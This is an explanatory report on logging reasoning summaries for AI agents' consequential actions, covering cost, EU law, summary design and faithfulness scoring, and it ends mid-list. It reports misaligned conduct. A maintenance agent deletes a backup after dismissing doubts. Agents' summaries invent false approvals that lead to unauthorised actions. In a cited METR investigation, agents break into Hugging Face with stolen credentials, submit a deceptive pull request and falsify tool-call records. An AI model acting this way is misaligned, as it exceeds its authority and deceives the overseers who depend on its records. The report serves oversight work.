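Cost is the most obvious excuse for omitting summaries, and an example with invented but plausible volumes can test it. In this example, an operator's agents complete 2,000 runs a day with 200 actions each, for a total of 400,000 actions. A summary is 150 tokens long, a full trace is 750 tokens, and each token takes up 4 bytes. Because prices differ between models and change often, the example uses a round $10 per million output tokens.

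| What the operator keeps | Tokens a day | Storage a day | Cost of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of every action | 60 million | 240 MB | $600 |
| The full trace of every action | 300 million | 1.2 GB | Nothing extra |
| A summary of the 2% of actions that are consequential | 1.2 million | 4.8 MB | $12 |

Storage costs very little at this scale. A year of summaries for every action takes up about 88 GB, and a year of full traces about 440 GB. If plain cloud storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, the operator would be paying about $2 a month for the summaries by the end of the year, or $11 for the traces. A searchable logging service may charge much more, but 88 GB would become a serious expense only at a far higher price.

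Writing the summaries costs more, if the operator has to pay for it. At the assumed price, summarising every action costs $600 a day, or $219,000 a year, while summarising only the consequential 2% costs about $4,400 a year. Each $1 change in the price per million tokens changes the daily bill for all actions by $60. If a separate model writes the summaries, it also has to read the traces, which adds $600 a day for all actions, or $12 for the 2%, at an assumed $2 per million input tokens. At these prices, an operator can reasonably object to summarising every harmless file listing, but has hardly any reason not to summarise deletions and payments.

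Often the provider writes the summary, and it may not charge extra for it. Anthropic doesn't, and OpenAI doesn't seem to either, judging by a single paid API run of the coin puzzle in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*. That run used 3,305 output tokens, of which 2,588 were reasoning, leaving 717 for everything else. The answer arrived in 711 pieces, each usually about one token, which leaves almost no tokens for the summary's 365 pieces.

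Delay may matter more than money. *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* reports that responses took one or two seconds longer after a developer switched from concise to detailed summaries. If each of 200 actions needs a separate response, the run takes between three and seven minutes longer. That hardly matters for overnight maintenance, but could be unacceptable for an agent talking to a customer.

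OpenTelemetry's concern about storage makes more sense for whole conversations. Each call to the model includes the history so far, so software that logs the full input of every call stores the early messages again and again. If every action adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a run of 200 actions produces about 20 million tokens of logged input, and 2,000 runs a day produce about 160 GB, more than 600 times the 240 MB of summaries. An operator who turns off all message content to save this space also loses the summaries, which would have explained what the agents did. It would be better to store each message once or to record only the model's output.

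### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules for AI, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that tidies a small company's disk would probably fall outside them. Three articles matter most:

- **Article 12** requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use.
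- **Article 19** requires the system's provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26** places the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, again for logs under its control.

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

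None of the three articles mentions reasoning. Article 12 refers to "events", which clearly include actions but may not include the reasons for them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act lists what logs must contain: the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. That list does not include reasons. One could argue that a log without reasons doesn't help anyone identify risks, but an operator could answer that its records of actions and results are enough. Until regulators or courts decide, operators can't be sure whether the Act requires summaries.

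The words "under its control" narrow the duty further. A trace that only the model provider can read is arguably not under the operator's control, although the encrypted copy in the operator's log might be. A summary that the operator has requested and saved is under its control, and the operator has to keep it if it is part of the automatic log. This gives operators an awkward incentive not to request summaries, because they then have less to retain.

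Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons, because it gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank that used an agent to refuse loans would struggle to give this explanation from a list of tool calls. An accurate reasoning summary could help, but the bank may choose how to produce the explanation.

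### Privacy and litigation

Data protection law, by contrast, discourages operators from keeping summaries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than it needs for its purpose and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. People can also ask for a copy of the data held about them, so an operator may have to show a customer what its support agent inferred about their health or debts.

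This is a good reason to keep summaries out of monitoring systems that every engineer can open, but a weaker reason to keep no summaries at all. Finding out why an agent harmed someone is a legitimate purpose, and often serves the person harmed. An operator can limit the data by keeping summaries only for consequential actions. In the case of the deleted backup, the agent's reasons concern folders and dates, so there is very little to mask.

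Fear of litigation is harder to assess, since few companies would say publicly that they avoid keeping records for this reason. If customers sued over the lost database, their lawyers could demand the log and would quote the line in which the agent noticed that files had changed overnight and explained it away. A summary can also misstate the agent's reasoning, and the company might then have to defend itself against a sentence written by the provider's software.

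Even if the company didn't keep the agent's reasoning summaries, the command and the missing folder would still be evidence of the deletion. Without the summaries, the company would find it harder to argue that the provider should share the blame, and harder to prevent a second deletion, which would look far worse in court than the first.

The legal risk also depends on timing. A company generally has no duty to create records for people who might sue it later, and it may delete old records under a routine policy. Once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can order remedies if electronic evidence is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be replaced. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court may tell the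 jury to presume that it was unfavourable to the party that lost it. Forgetting to suspend an automatic 30-day deletion can therefore create a separate legal problem.

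## How to write a summary for a consequential action

An operator who wants usable reasons in the log has to arrange for them before the agent runs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide which actions need a summary.
2. Save the agent's reasoning before the action runs.
3. Write the summary.
4. Link each statement to its source.
5. Store the summary under the action's identifier.

Most of this advice is untested, including the parts that come from published designs. Researchers have tested a few parts, such as a reason field in the tool call and automatic checks on the record, but they didn't measure whether a summary helps an investigator find the cause of an incident.

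An operator who can get the full trace should keep it, but a trace alone is hard to use. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in reasoning traces called them too long and repetitive. Several couldn't connect premises to conclusions once the model had corrected itself or changed direction.

### Which actions need one

Published guidance on this choice is thin. Ezell and colleagues come closest, with advice on when to keep logs for longer. Their examples are agents that help users make financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account, or view weapons-related content. These are kinds of deployment, whereas an operator has to sort individual tool calls. A call probably needs a summary if it meets any of these criteria:

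- It deletes or overwrites something that the operator can't easily restore.
- It moves money or commits someone to paying.
- It sends a message or data outside the organisation.
- It changes anyone's access rights, including the agent's own.
- It changes a system that other people are using.
- It changes anything at all after the agent has read text from an untrusted source, such as an incoming email.

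A payment tool always meets one of these conditions. The command line is harder to classify, because the agent uses it both to list files and to erase them. A software search for `rm` would miss a short Python script that deletes a folder. It is safer to treat every command as consequential unless it is on a list of read-only commands. This produces some unnecessary summaries, but they cost little at the prices worked out earlier.

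The agent shouldn't decide which of its own actions are consequential. In the backup case, it thought the folder was rubbish, so it would have rated the deletion as routine. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, describe a checking system with a sensible rule. The agent states how risky its action is, but it can't lower the rating already on the operator's server. If the agent's rating is too low, the action goes to a person for review.

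### Saving the reasoning before the action runs

In OpenAI's weather example, the tool call and its result are easy to match because they share an identifier. The reasoning item has a different identifier, so the operator's software has to record that the reasoning arrived with the call. It should do this before it runs the call.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a collection of design patterns for agents, proposes writing a log entry before each action and another if the action fails. Writing the first entry beforehand leaves a record even if the action crashes the machine. That entry should also go to a different machine, since the maintenance agent could delete anything on its own disk, including a log.

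Only the reasoning trace has to be saved before the action. A second model can summarise it hours later, but the software should withhold the outcome from that model. If the model's input shows that the backup is gone, for example, the summary may give the agent's passing doubt more weight than it had at the time.

If an agent makes a consequential call without readable reasoning, the software can hold the call and ask the agent for a reason. Delaying an overnight deletion until morning usually does little harm.

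### Three ways to produce the text

| Method | What it needs from the provider | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model condenses the trace | The readable trace | Tokens to read the trace and write the summary | A tidy account without the doubts and dead ends |
| The agent fills in a rationale field | Ordinary tool calling | Extra output and a short delay before the action | A plausible justification for a choice it has already made |
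| Software copies passages from the trace | The readable trace | Almost nothing with fixed rules, more if a model selects the passages | Passages without their context, or a missed doubt |

A second model can write the summary. The software numbers the messages in the run, passes them to this model, and asks it to cite a message number for each statement. Code then checks the citations. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends citations because models that read logs sometimes claim to have found things that clearly aren't there. It also advises splitting long transcripts and rechecking the setup against human judgements whenever the model changes. The guide's contributors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation METR. Their advice comes from practice, and the guide doesn't measure how much each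 precaution helps.

Vineis and colleagues have tested a similar approach. In their system, a model proposes statements about a run, each with a pointer to the log, and ordinary code rejects any statement without a valid pointer. In tests on two sets of agent tasks with three agent designs, the reports were substantially more faithful to the log than those from a model simply asked to write a report. This is good evidence for pointers, though the reports described the agents' behaviour, not their hidden reasoning. It is also easier for code to check that a passage exists than to check that it supports the statement.

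The instructions given to a summariser strongly affect what the summary leaves out. *SpatialOPSD* (2026) condenses the traces of coding agents into training material for another model. It instructs the summariser to drop failed attempts and present the evidence "as if the agent had gone straight to it". That may suit a training set, but an incident record needs to show what the agent tried and what failed.

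*MEMENTO* (2026) compresses long reasoning so that a model can work with less text, and its prompt is a better starting point. Under this prompt, the summariser must keep important rejected attempts and must not invent facts, re-solve the problem or correct mistakes. Leaving mistakes uncorrected is essential because one of them may have caused the incident. The target length of about 10% of the original is too short for this purpose, since a 750-token trace would shrink to 75 tokens.

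This method needs the raw trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns against treating raw traces and provider-made summaries as interchangeable. If the operator has only the provider's summary, a second model can sort it into fields but can't recover a doubt that the summary omits.

**A rationale field.** The operator adds a text field to the definition of each consequential tool and asks the agent to fill it in before the other arguments. The software saves the text, removes it from the call and runs the tool as usual. Strictly, this produces a stated rationale and not a summary, but it belongs in the same place in the log. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, describe the order of writing with an equation:

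P(arguments, reason | input) = P(reason | input) × P(arguments | input, reason)

The agent writes the reason first so that it can use it when choosing the arguments. If the reason field came last, the agent would be explaining a command it had already written. This order doesn't guarantee that the reason has any influence, since the model could ignore what it wrote.

Wei and colleagues tested the field with seven models from 2024 on ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 web services. The average share of completed tasks rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, with GPT-4o going from 57.5% to 59.2%. GPT-4o also compared the arguments from both versions, and rated those written with the field better in 69.6% of cases and those written without it better in 18.2%. So the field seems to help performance slightly, at least for models of that generation. The experiment didn't test whether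 the reasons were true. An agent may have made its choice before it fills in the field, and *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found that poker-playing agents sometimes reached decisions that contradicted their own reasoning.

*ToolRegistry* (2025), a software library for managing an agent's tools, lets an operator turn such a field on or off for each tool, for example on for payments and off for weather forecasts. Copying these designs can cause two problems. Wei and colleagues make the field optional, but a consequential action needs a required one. The software also removes the reason before the tool runs, so a log that records only what the tool received will not contain it.

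To build a summary from copied passages, the software splits the trace into numbered sentences, selects some, and copies them word for word with their positions. It can select them with simple rules, such as taking every sentence that mentions the folder or contains "probably" or "assume". Rules like these miss many relevant sentences. Dubois and colleagues searched agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals, but manual review found clear refusals with none of those words. A model can select the sentences instead, returning only their numbers so that it can't alter the wording.

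A summary that quotes the trace word for word can still mislead through what it selects. Suppose the trace says "This could be a live backup" and, two sentences later, "No, the note settles it". Quoting either sentence alone would misrepresent what the agent concluded, so the summary should include the sentences around each passage it quotes.

For a model accessed through a provider, the best approach is probably to require a rationale field and save it separately from the provider's summary, so that a reviewer can see where the two differ. An operator with access to raw traces can have a second model write the summary and quote doubts and assumptions exactly.

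### Reasons from earlier steps

The reasoning logged with a tool call usually covers only what the model wrote since the last tool result. Suppose the maintenance agent read the note at step 7 and concluded that the folder was disposable. At step 8 it listed the files, saw that some had changed overnight, and explained this away. Its reasoning at step 9 might then be "The folder can go. Removing it now." An accurate summary of that text could leave out all the reasons for the deletion, because they are in steps 7 and 8.

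The problem is worse in long runs. An agent might decide at step 12 that any folder with "archive" in its name is safe to delete, and act on this at step 180. A rationale field doesn't fully solve this, because the earlier reasoning may have dropped out of the model's input by then, and the agent would have to guess why it made its plan.

The summariser could read everything up to the action. At 750 tokens of reasoning per step, a 200-step run comes to 150,000 tokens, or about 30 cents at the $2 per million assumed earlier. That is affordable for a few deletions, but models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. The software could instead condense each stretch of reasoning as it arrives and pass these notes forward, as MEMENTO does. However, the notes might leave out a detail, such as a file date, that looked trivial at the time.

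A third option is to record decisions when the agent makes them. *Work Agents* (2026) describes software that saves each decision with its goal, constraints and references to the evidence. The deletion at step 9 would then point back to the decision at step 7.

An agent should write one summary per decision rather than one per action, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes for evidence records. This avoids a dozen copies of the same text when an agent writes a loop that deletes a dozen folders. Each deletion still needs its own short entry that points to the decision and states whether the agent looked at that folder. One action can also result from two decisions. In the backup case, the agent judged the folder disposable and chose to delete it rather than move it.

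### Fixed fields or free text

Free text is easier to read than fixed fields, but omissions are harder to spot. A reviewer will notice an empty field marked "doubt". Fixed fields also allow some automatic checking. Zhu and Wang's system requires the agent to state, among other things, the purpose of the action, the tool, the expected effect, the risk, its uncertainty and any untrusted text involved. The server checks what it can against facts it holds independently and treats the agent's prose as advisory.

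They tested it on 136 invented scenarios, of which 96 contained a serious contradiction, such as an explanation that named a different target from the command:

| What the system checked | Contradictory actions it let through |
|---|---|
| That some explanation existed | 62.5% |
| That the required fields were present and valid | 57.3% |
| That the fields matched the command | 36.5% |
| All fields, against the server's own facts | 0% |

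Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the rules, so the zero shows only that the software follows its rules. In the free-text condition, nothing read the text, and the 62.5% equals the share of task types (five out of eight) that didn't go to review anyway. The experiment shows that an explanation nobody reads gives no protection, but it doesn't show that free text is less accurate than fields.

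In a smaller trial, four hosted models filled in the fields for 12 invented tasks. The system reached the intended verdict in 71 of 96 first attempts and in 66 of 96 after the models received automatic feedback, so models can't yet be relied on to complete such a form correctly.

The checks would not have caught the mistake in the backup case either, because the tool, the folder and the agent's permission all matched. The system might have sent the deletion to a person because deleting is risky, but the server had no information about whether anyone still needed the files.

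A reasonable compromise is a set of fixed headings with a sentence or two under each. The summary should keep names and numbers exact and state any important open issues, because reviewers need both. *HarnessBridge* (2026), which trains a controller that manages what an agent sees, gives its summaries the lowest mark if they read like general descriptions without exact values such as file paths and error codes. It also penalises them for omitting important open issues, including hypotheses that the agent has not verified.

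### Blanks and guesses

An empty field can have several causes, so the software should record which one applies:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | The model used no reasoning tokens |
| Withheld | The model used reasoning tokens, but the operator received no readable text |
| Redacted | A filter removed part of the text |
| Not stated | The text is readable but gives no reason for this action |

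The record should also identify the kind of text it is based on, because "not stated" is much more informative when the source is a full trace than when it is a provider's summary. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing agent logs, provides a precedent. In April 2026, its developers changed it to label full reasoning, reasoning summaries and redacted reasoning differently when it shows them to a model (Meridian Labs, 2026).

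A summariser given a form may fill in every field, even when the run doesn't provide enough evidence. *GenMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, has a useful instruction against this. If a run contains only a final answer, the summariser must mark it "low-evidence" instead of "pretending a procedure was observed".

Some inference is helpful as long as readers can recognise it. Vineis and colleagues separate what the agent wrote from what its tools returned. A summary can use short tags to mark the task, the agent's words, tool results and the summariser's own inferences. For example, a summariser who writes that the agent believed the note was up to date is inferring this from the deletion, unless the trace records that belief.

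### Links and storage

Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the documentation for part of Inspect Scout, shows how a summary can link to the messages it cites. The software labels messages [M1], [M2] and so on, the model cites those labels, and the software converts them into permanent message identifiers. By default, the software removes system messages, which often contain the operator's instructions. An operator who wants the summary to cover the agent's authority should turn that setting off.

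Links should lead to saved copies. The note that called the folder obsolete was inside the folder, so the agent deleted the note along with the backup. A link to the note would no longer work, but the tool result from step 7 still contains its text.

The finished summary goes into the log under the tool call's identifier, with the run, the step, the decision, and the versions of the agent's model and the summariser. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends adding the relevant policy and the data the agent touched. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links the session, plan, tool call and permission, so an investigator could find every call that used a particular permission after the plan changed. The five-plane architecture masks private details in each record, then seals it cryptographically so that later changes can be detected.

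The agent's account shouldn't be the only record of what it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores the agent's reported steps and reasoning beside records from three independent monitors, which watch tool traffic, shell commands and file changes. A separate process scores how well the two match. This check would catch an agent that reported moving a folder it had deleted, but it couldn't confirm the agent's reason.

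### Two summaries of the same deletion

Here is a bad summary of the backup deletion:

> The agent needed to free at least 200 GB on the data disk. It reviewed the largest folders and found archive_old (240 GB) suitable for removal. It confirmed from a note in the folder that the folder was obsolete. It also considered compressing logs, but that would have saved only about 15 GB. The agent then removed the folder in line with its instructions, which freed the required space without affecting any running service.

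This summary reads well and is mostly true, but it omits that the agent never checked for another copy of the files and that it noticed the overnight changes. The word "confirmed" makes an old note sound like proof, and the last sentence states what the agent expected as if it were established. A manager who read this would probably conclude that the note was the only problem.

A good summary is less pleasant to read:

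```
action       call_0417_09 (maintenance-0417, step 9)
decision     delete archive_old, made at step 7
source       full trace and tool results, steps 1-9
goal         Free at least 200 GB. [task]
evidence     Folder size 240 GB. [tool, step 5]
             Note calls folder obsolete. [tool, step 7]
rejected     Compressing old logs: about 15 GB. [agent, step 6]
authority    Task says to remove files that nobody
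             needs any more. [task]
doubt        "Some files changed last night. Probably
             leftovers of an old job." [agent, step 8]
not checked  Whether another copy exists: no search and
             no mention in steps 1-9.
             Which job wrote last night's files.
reversible   Moving the folder: not stated in the trace.
inferred     Agent took the note to be up to date.
expected     240 GB free, no running service affected.
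             [agent, step 9]
```

The "not checked" field is the hardest to fill in, because the trace has no entry for a check the agent never made. The summariser has to search the whole run for missing checks and state which steps it searched. To identify what is missing, it needs a short list of expected checks for each type of action, which the operator should write. For a deletion, these would include looking for another copy, recent changes and a reversible alternative. For a payment, they might be confirming the recipient's identity and whether someone has already paid the invoice.

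## Whether the summary matches the full reasoning

A summary can have all the right headings and still misrepresent the full reasoning trace. Anyone with both texts can measure how far they differ, but the comparison doesn't test whether the trace reflects what led the model to act.

### How condensing goes wrong

A summariser shortens a trace by cutting what it judges redundant, and it is likely to cut doubts that the agent raised and then dismissed. *R3* (2025), a paper on models that grade text, uses a prompt that tells a model to shorten the traces of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, by removing "redundant or unnecessary thinking loops". In the backup case, the agent noticed that files had changed overnight, explained this away and went back to its plan. A summariser following that prompt could easily treat this as an unnecessary loop and remove it. It could just as easily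 cut the options the agent rejected, because they don't appear in the final command.

Summarisers also rearrange events into a neater order. The maintenance agent picked out archive_old for its size at step 5 and read the note at step 7. A summariser might write that the agent found an obsolete folder of 240 GB and deleted it. That is true, but it puts the note's description of the folder before its size, so a reader would assume that the note led the agent to the folder. With the steps in their original order, a reader can see that the agent may have wanted the space first and then found a justification.

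Traces are often disjointed, and a summariser may add links that aren't there. If the trace contains "Note says obsolete" and, two steps later, "Removing it now", a summary that joins them with "because" has added an inference. A summariser can also turn a guess into a fact. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when a run gets too long for the model's input. In one set of 64 summaries with an invented restriction, usually that some action needed approval, 46 followed reasoning that had connected the action with approval, often only as a guess, such as "Before publishing, I might need approval".

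Finally, a summariser may adopt the agent's own description of what it did. The maintenance agent mistakenly believed that the files it removed were leftovers, so the summary "The agent removed leftover files" would present that mistake as fact. Writing "The agent removed files it believed were leftovers" avoids the problem.

### Scoring a summary

To score a summary, a reviewer splits it and the trace into single statements, matches them up and calculates two figures:

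- **Precision** is the share of the summary's statements that the trace supports. Additions lower it.
- **Coverage** is the share of the trace's relevant statements that appear in the summary. Omissions lower it.

Suppose that the trace of the backup deletion differs from the earlier version in one respect: this time the agent wrote that it hadn't checked for another copy of the files. The trace has 12 statements that bear on the decision, and a model condenses them as follows:

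> The agent needed to free at least 200 GB. It found that archive_old took up 240 GB, while compressing old logs would have freed only about 15 GB. The folder had a note marking it as obsolete. The agent confirmed that nobody used the folder and expected no effect on running services.

| Statement in the trace | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The data disk is 96% full. | No |
| The task requires at least 200 GB of free space. | Yes |
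| archive_old takes up 240 GB. | Yes |
| No other folder is large enough on its own. | No |
| Compressing old logs would free only about 15 GB. | Yes |
| A note in the folder calls it obsolete. | Yes |
| The task covers files that nobody needs any more. | No |
| Some files in the folder changed last night. | No |
| They are probably leftovers of an old job. | No |
| I haven't checked whether another copy exists. | No |
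| The note outweighs the recent changes. | No |
| Deleting the folder should not affect any running service. | Yes |

The summary has six statements. The trace supports five of them, and each matches a different one of the 12. The other, that the agent "confirmed that nobody used the folder", is false. Precision is therefore 5/6 (83%), and coverage is 5/12 (42%).

Coverage of 42% isn't necessarily bad, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. But precision and coverage both give every statement the same weight. If the summariser had replaced the sentence about compressing logs with "It had not checked whether another copy existed", the scores would still be 83% and 42%, but a reviewer would have learned that the agent deleted the folder without knowing whether it held the only copy. A longer summary that dropped the false statement and included everything in the table except the missing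 check would score 100% for precision and 92% for coverage, even though it left out the most important statement.

The figures are even less useful if the agent never thought about another copy, as in the original version of the example. The trace then has 11 relevant statements, and a summary that included all of them would score 100% on both measures. Only the operator's list of expected checks would show that the agent had missed one.

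The reviewer can also use that list to calculate a better score, which counts critical statements separately. The reviewer marks these in the trace before reading the summary, so that the summary doesn't influence the choice. This trace has four: the overnight changes, the agent's explanation of them, the missing check and the decision to trust the note anyway. The summary contains none of them, so its critical coverage is 0/4. The reviewer should also write out each unsupported statement, because "confirmed that nobody used the folder" is a far worse error than a slightly wrong folder size.

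Choosing the critical statements takes judgement, and it is much easier after an incident, such as the loss of a backup. The choice also reflects what a reader finds important, which may differ from what influenced the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that existing tests of faithfulness generally examine a model or a whole response and not the role of each step, so they don't establish which statements influenced the model.

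The scores also depend on how the reviewer splits the text into statements. Counting the overnight changes and their explanation as one statement would raise coverage to 5/11, or 45%, for the same summary. Scores are therefore comparable only if the reviewer splits the text by the same rules each time.

How much a clean result proves depends on the sample size. If an operator compares 60 randomly chosen summaries with their traces and finds no critical omissions, the true share of summaries with one could still be almost 5%. At 5%, a sample of 60 would contain none about one time in 22 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

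A model can judge whether a summary matches the full reasoning, but its judgments need checking against people's. In Chu's study, two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether summaries contained false permissions or restrictions. The runs agreed closely in the main sets, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.82 and 1.00. A human author who judged 60 of the items without AI tools agreed with the runs on 78%, for a kappa of 0.38. That author and a second human reader both found errors more often than the runs did. Two runs of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

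### What a single omission can do

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how much one missing statement can change what an agent does. Chen gave agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. In some runs, software replaced the older part of the conversation with a short summary before the request. None of the seven models broke a rule when they could see the full history, but they did in 30% of runs with the summary.

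That comparison changes many things at once, so Chen also ran a test with GLM-5.1 that varied only whether the summary included the rule. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen restored it to the same summary. The two summaries would get nearly the same coverage score, which shows that a summary can be almost complete and still lack the statement the outcome depends on. The experiment tested a model that had to act, not an investigator who has to explain what happened, so it doesn't measure how often people draw the wrong conclusion.

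When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. In a test with three models, agents that worked from GLM's summaries broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs, compared with 33% to 93% for agents that worked from summaries by DeepSeek or Claude. An operator should therefore test the summariser it plans to use at the length it plans to allow.

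### Experiments on open-weight models

In *R3*, five annotators rated a sample of 84 shortened DeepSeek-R1 traces for faithfulness to the originals, giving an average of 2.8, apparently out of 3. This is encouraging, but an average rating has the same weakness as coverage, because a summary could omit one decisive doubt and still deserve a high score. The traces also came from grading tasks, which don't involve actions such as deletions or payments.

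The loss can be much greater when a model isn't asked for a summary and simply writes its answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. Young then took the 10,506 cases in which the model had followed the hint to a wrong answer, and searched the trace and the visible answer for words related to it:

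| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When the hint appeared in the trace, it also appeared in the answer only 37% of the time, but hints that appeared in the answer were nearly always in the trace too. In scoring terms, the answers had high precision (they rarely added an influence) but low coverage (they often left one out). The share of cases where the hint appeared only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

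The keyword search is crude because its terms include ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which a trace of several thousand words has far more chances to contain than a short answer does. The figures also don't measure how often summaries are wrong, since nobody had asked the models to report their reasoning. They are more relevant to an operator who logs only an agent's visible messages and assumes that anything important will appear there.

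Chu's agents did write summaries on request, and some of these contained permissions or restrictions that didn't exist. The agents worked on invented office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what they were allowed to do, so there was a definite right answer. These are the results for one set of fresh tasks:

| Model | Summaries | With an invented restriction | With a false approval |
|---|---|---|---|
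| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |

If the AI readers were right, these rates are minimums, because the readers saw only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. The gpt-oss-20b results are more relevant to reasoning summaries, because that model still had access to its earlier reasoning when it wrote the summary and Qwen3-8B didn't. The operator in the earlier cost example has 8,000 consequential actions a day, so a rate of 1.3% would mean about 100 summaries a day that contain a false approval.

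In one case, an employee approved the renaming of a folder at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3. The summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal. A new instance of the agent, given only that summary, renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent didn't rename the folder in any of the four runs. Across two sets of runs, replacing false statements of approval in this way reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. However, Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48, which could easily be chance. An investigator who relied on such a summary would also wrongly conclude that the agent had permission.

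Better instructions may not stop agents from inventing restrictions in their summaries. Chu tried a prompt that set fixed headings, including one for approvals, and told the agent to include only facts it had seen. Qwen3-8B still invented restrictions in 14 of 237 summaries, or 5.9%, compared with an estimated 7.4% under the ordinary prompt. The samples are too small to show whether the new prompt helped.

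There is less direct evidence about the summaries that providers sell. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report that they incidentally found a considerable number of commercial summaries that misrepresented the reasoning. A provider has both the summaries and the full reasoning, so it could settle the question by publishing precision and critical coverage for a large sample of agent runs.

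### AI-written accounts of incidents

Investigators also use models to summarise whole incidents, a harder task with more material. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested this at Google with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents, including phishing attacks and exposed passwords. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received the notes analysts made while investigating. These notes are somewhat like a reasoning trace, since they record hypotheses as they arise and can contain statements that later prove wrong.

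In 211 comparisons, analysts read the incident file and chose between the model's summary and one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the colleague's summary in 61% of the comparisons. The model's summary omitted critical details in 35% and contained factual errors in 42%.

Those percentages describe an old model. The experiments ran from July to December 2024, although the paper appeared in August 2025, and Google has since released several generations of Gemini. The percentages also depend on what the analysts noticed. The median analyst spent less than three and a half minutes on each incident, so they probably missed some errors.

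A newer and much stronger model still made serious mistakes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read all this themselves, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do it. These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages.

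Some of the errors went unnoticed for some time. While preparing an early figure, one AI analyst missed a large amount of data. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. Searches were also unreliable. A search for transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their tool calls found 96 but missed several that the investigators knew about. Results also varied with the criteria. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches had put the figure at around 50%.

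In the most instructive error, the AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that an agent's draft pull request (a proposed change to shared code) was malicious and deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to submit it to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. When the investigators had another AI analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the request and, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have too.

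Both AI analysts had adopted the point of view of the agent they were supposed to examine. In this case, a second opinion from the same model made the account worse. METR found no sign that either analyst had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. It warns that the anecdotes in its own report may be too charitable about the agents' deception, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

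METR doesn't give an overall error rate, so we can't tell from its experience whether GPT-5.6 Sol is more accurate than the model in the Google study. Changing the prompts helped somewhat. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they also believe that they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

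The Google study suggests having a model draft the summary and an analyst edit it. When analysts edited the model's drafts, reviewers preferred the edited version in 77% of comparisons and the original human summary in 11%. Those analysts could check the drafts against the incident file. An editor who sees only the summary can improve its style but can't tell whether it leaves out a doubt that appears in the full reasoning. In the deleted backup incident, a person can read all nine steps of the trace. In an investigation as large as METR's, people can read only a selection, and they should choose some of it at random because an AI analyst won't direct them to passages it has overlooked.

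## Whether the stated reasoning caused the action

An accurate summary of an unfaithful reasoning trace still gives the wrong reason for an action. Researchers test for unfaithfulness by changing something the model reads or writes and checking whether its output changes too. Much of this work uses multiple-choice questions because a changed answer is easy to spot.

### Planting a hint

The most common test has four steps:

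1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
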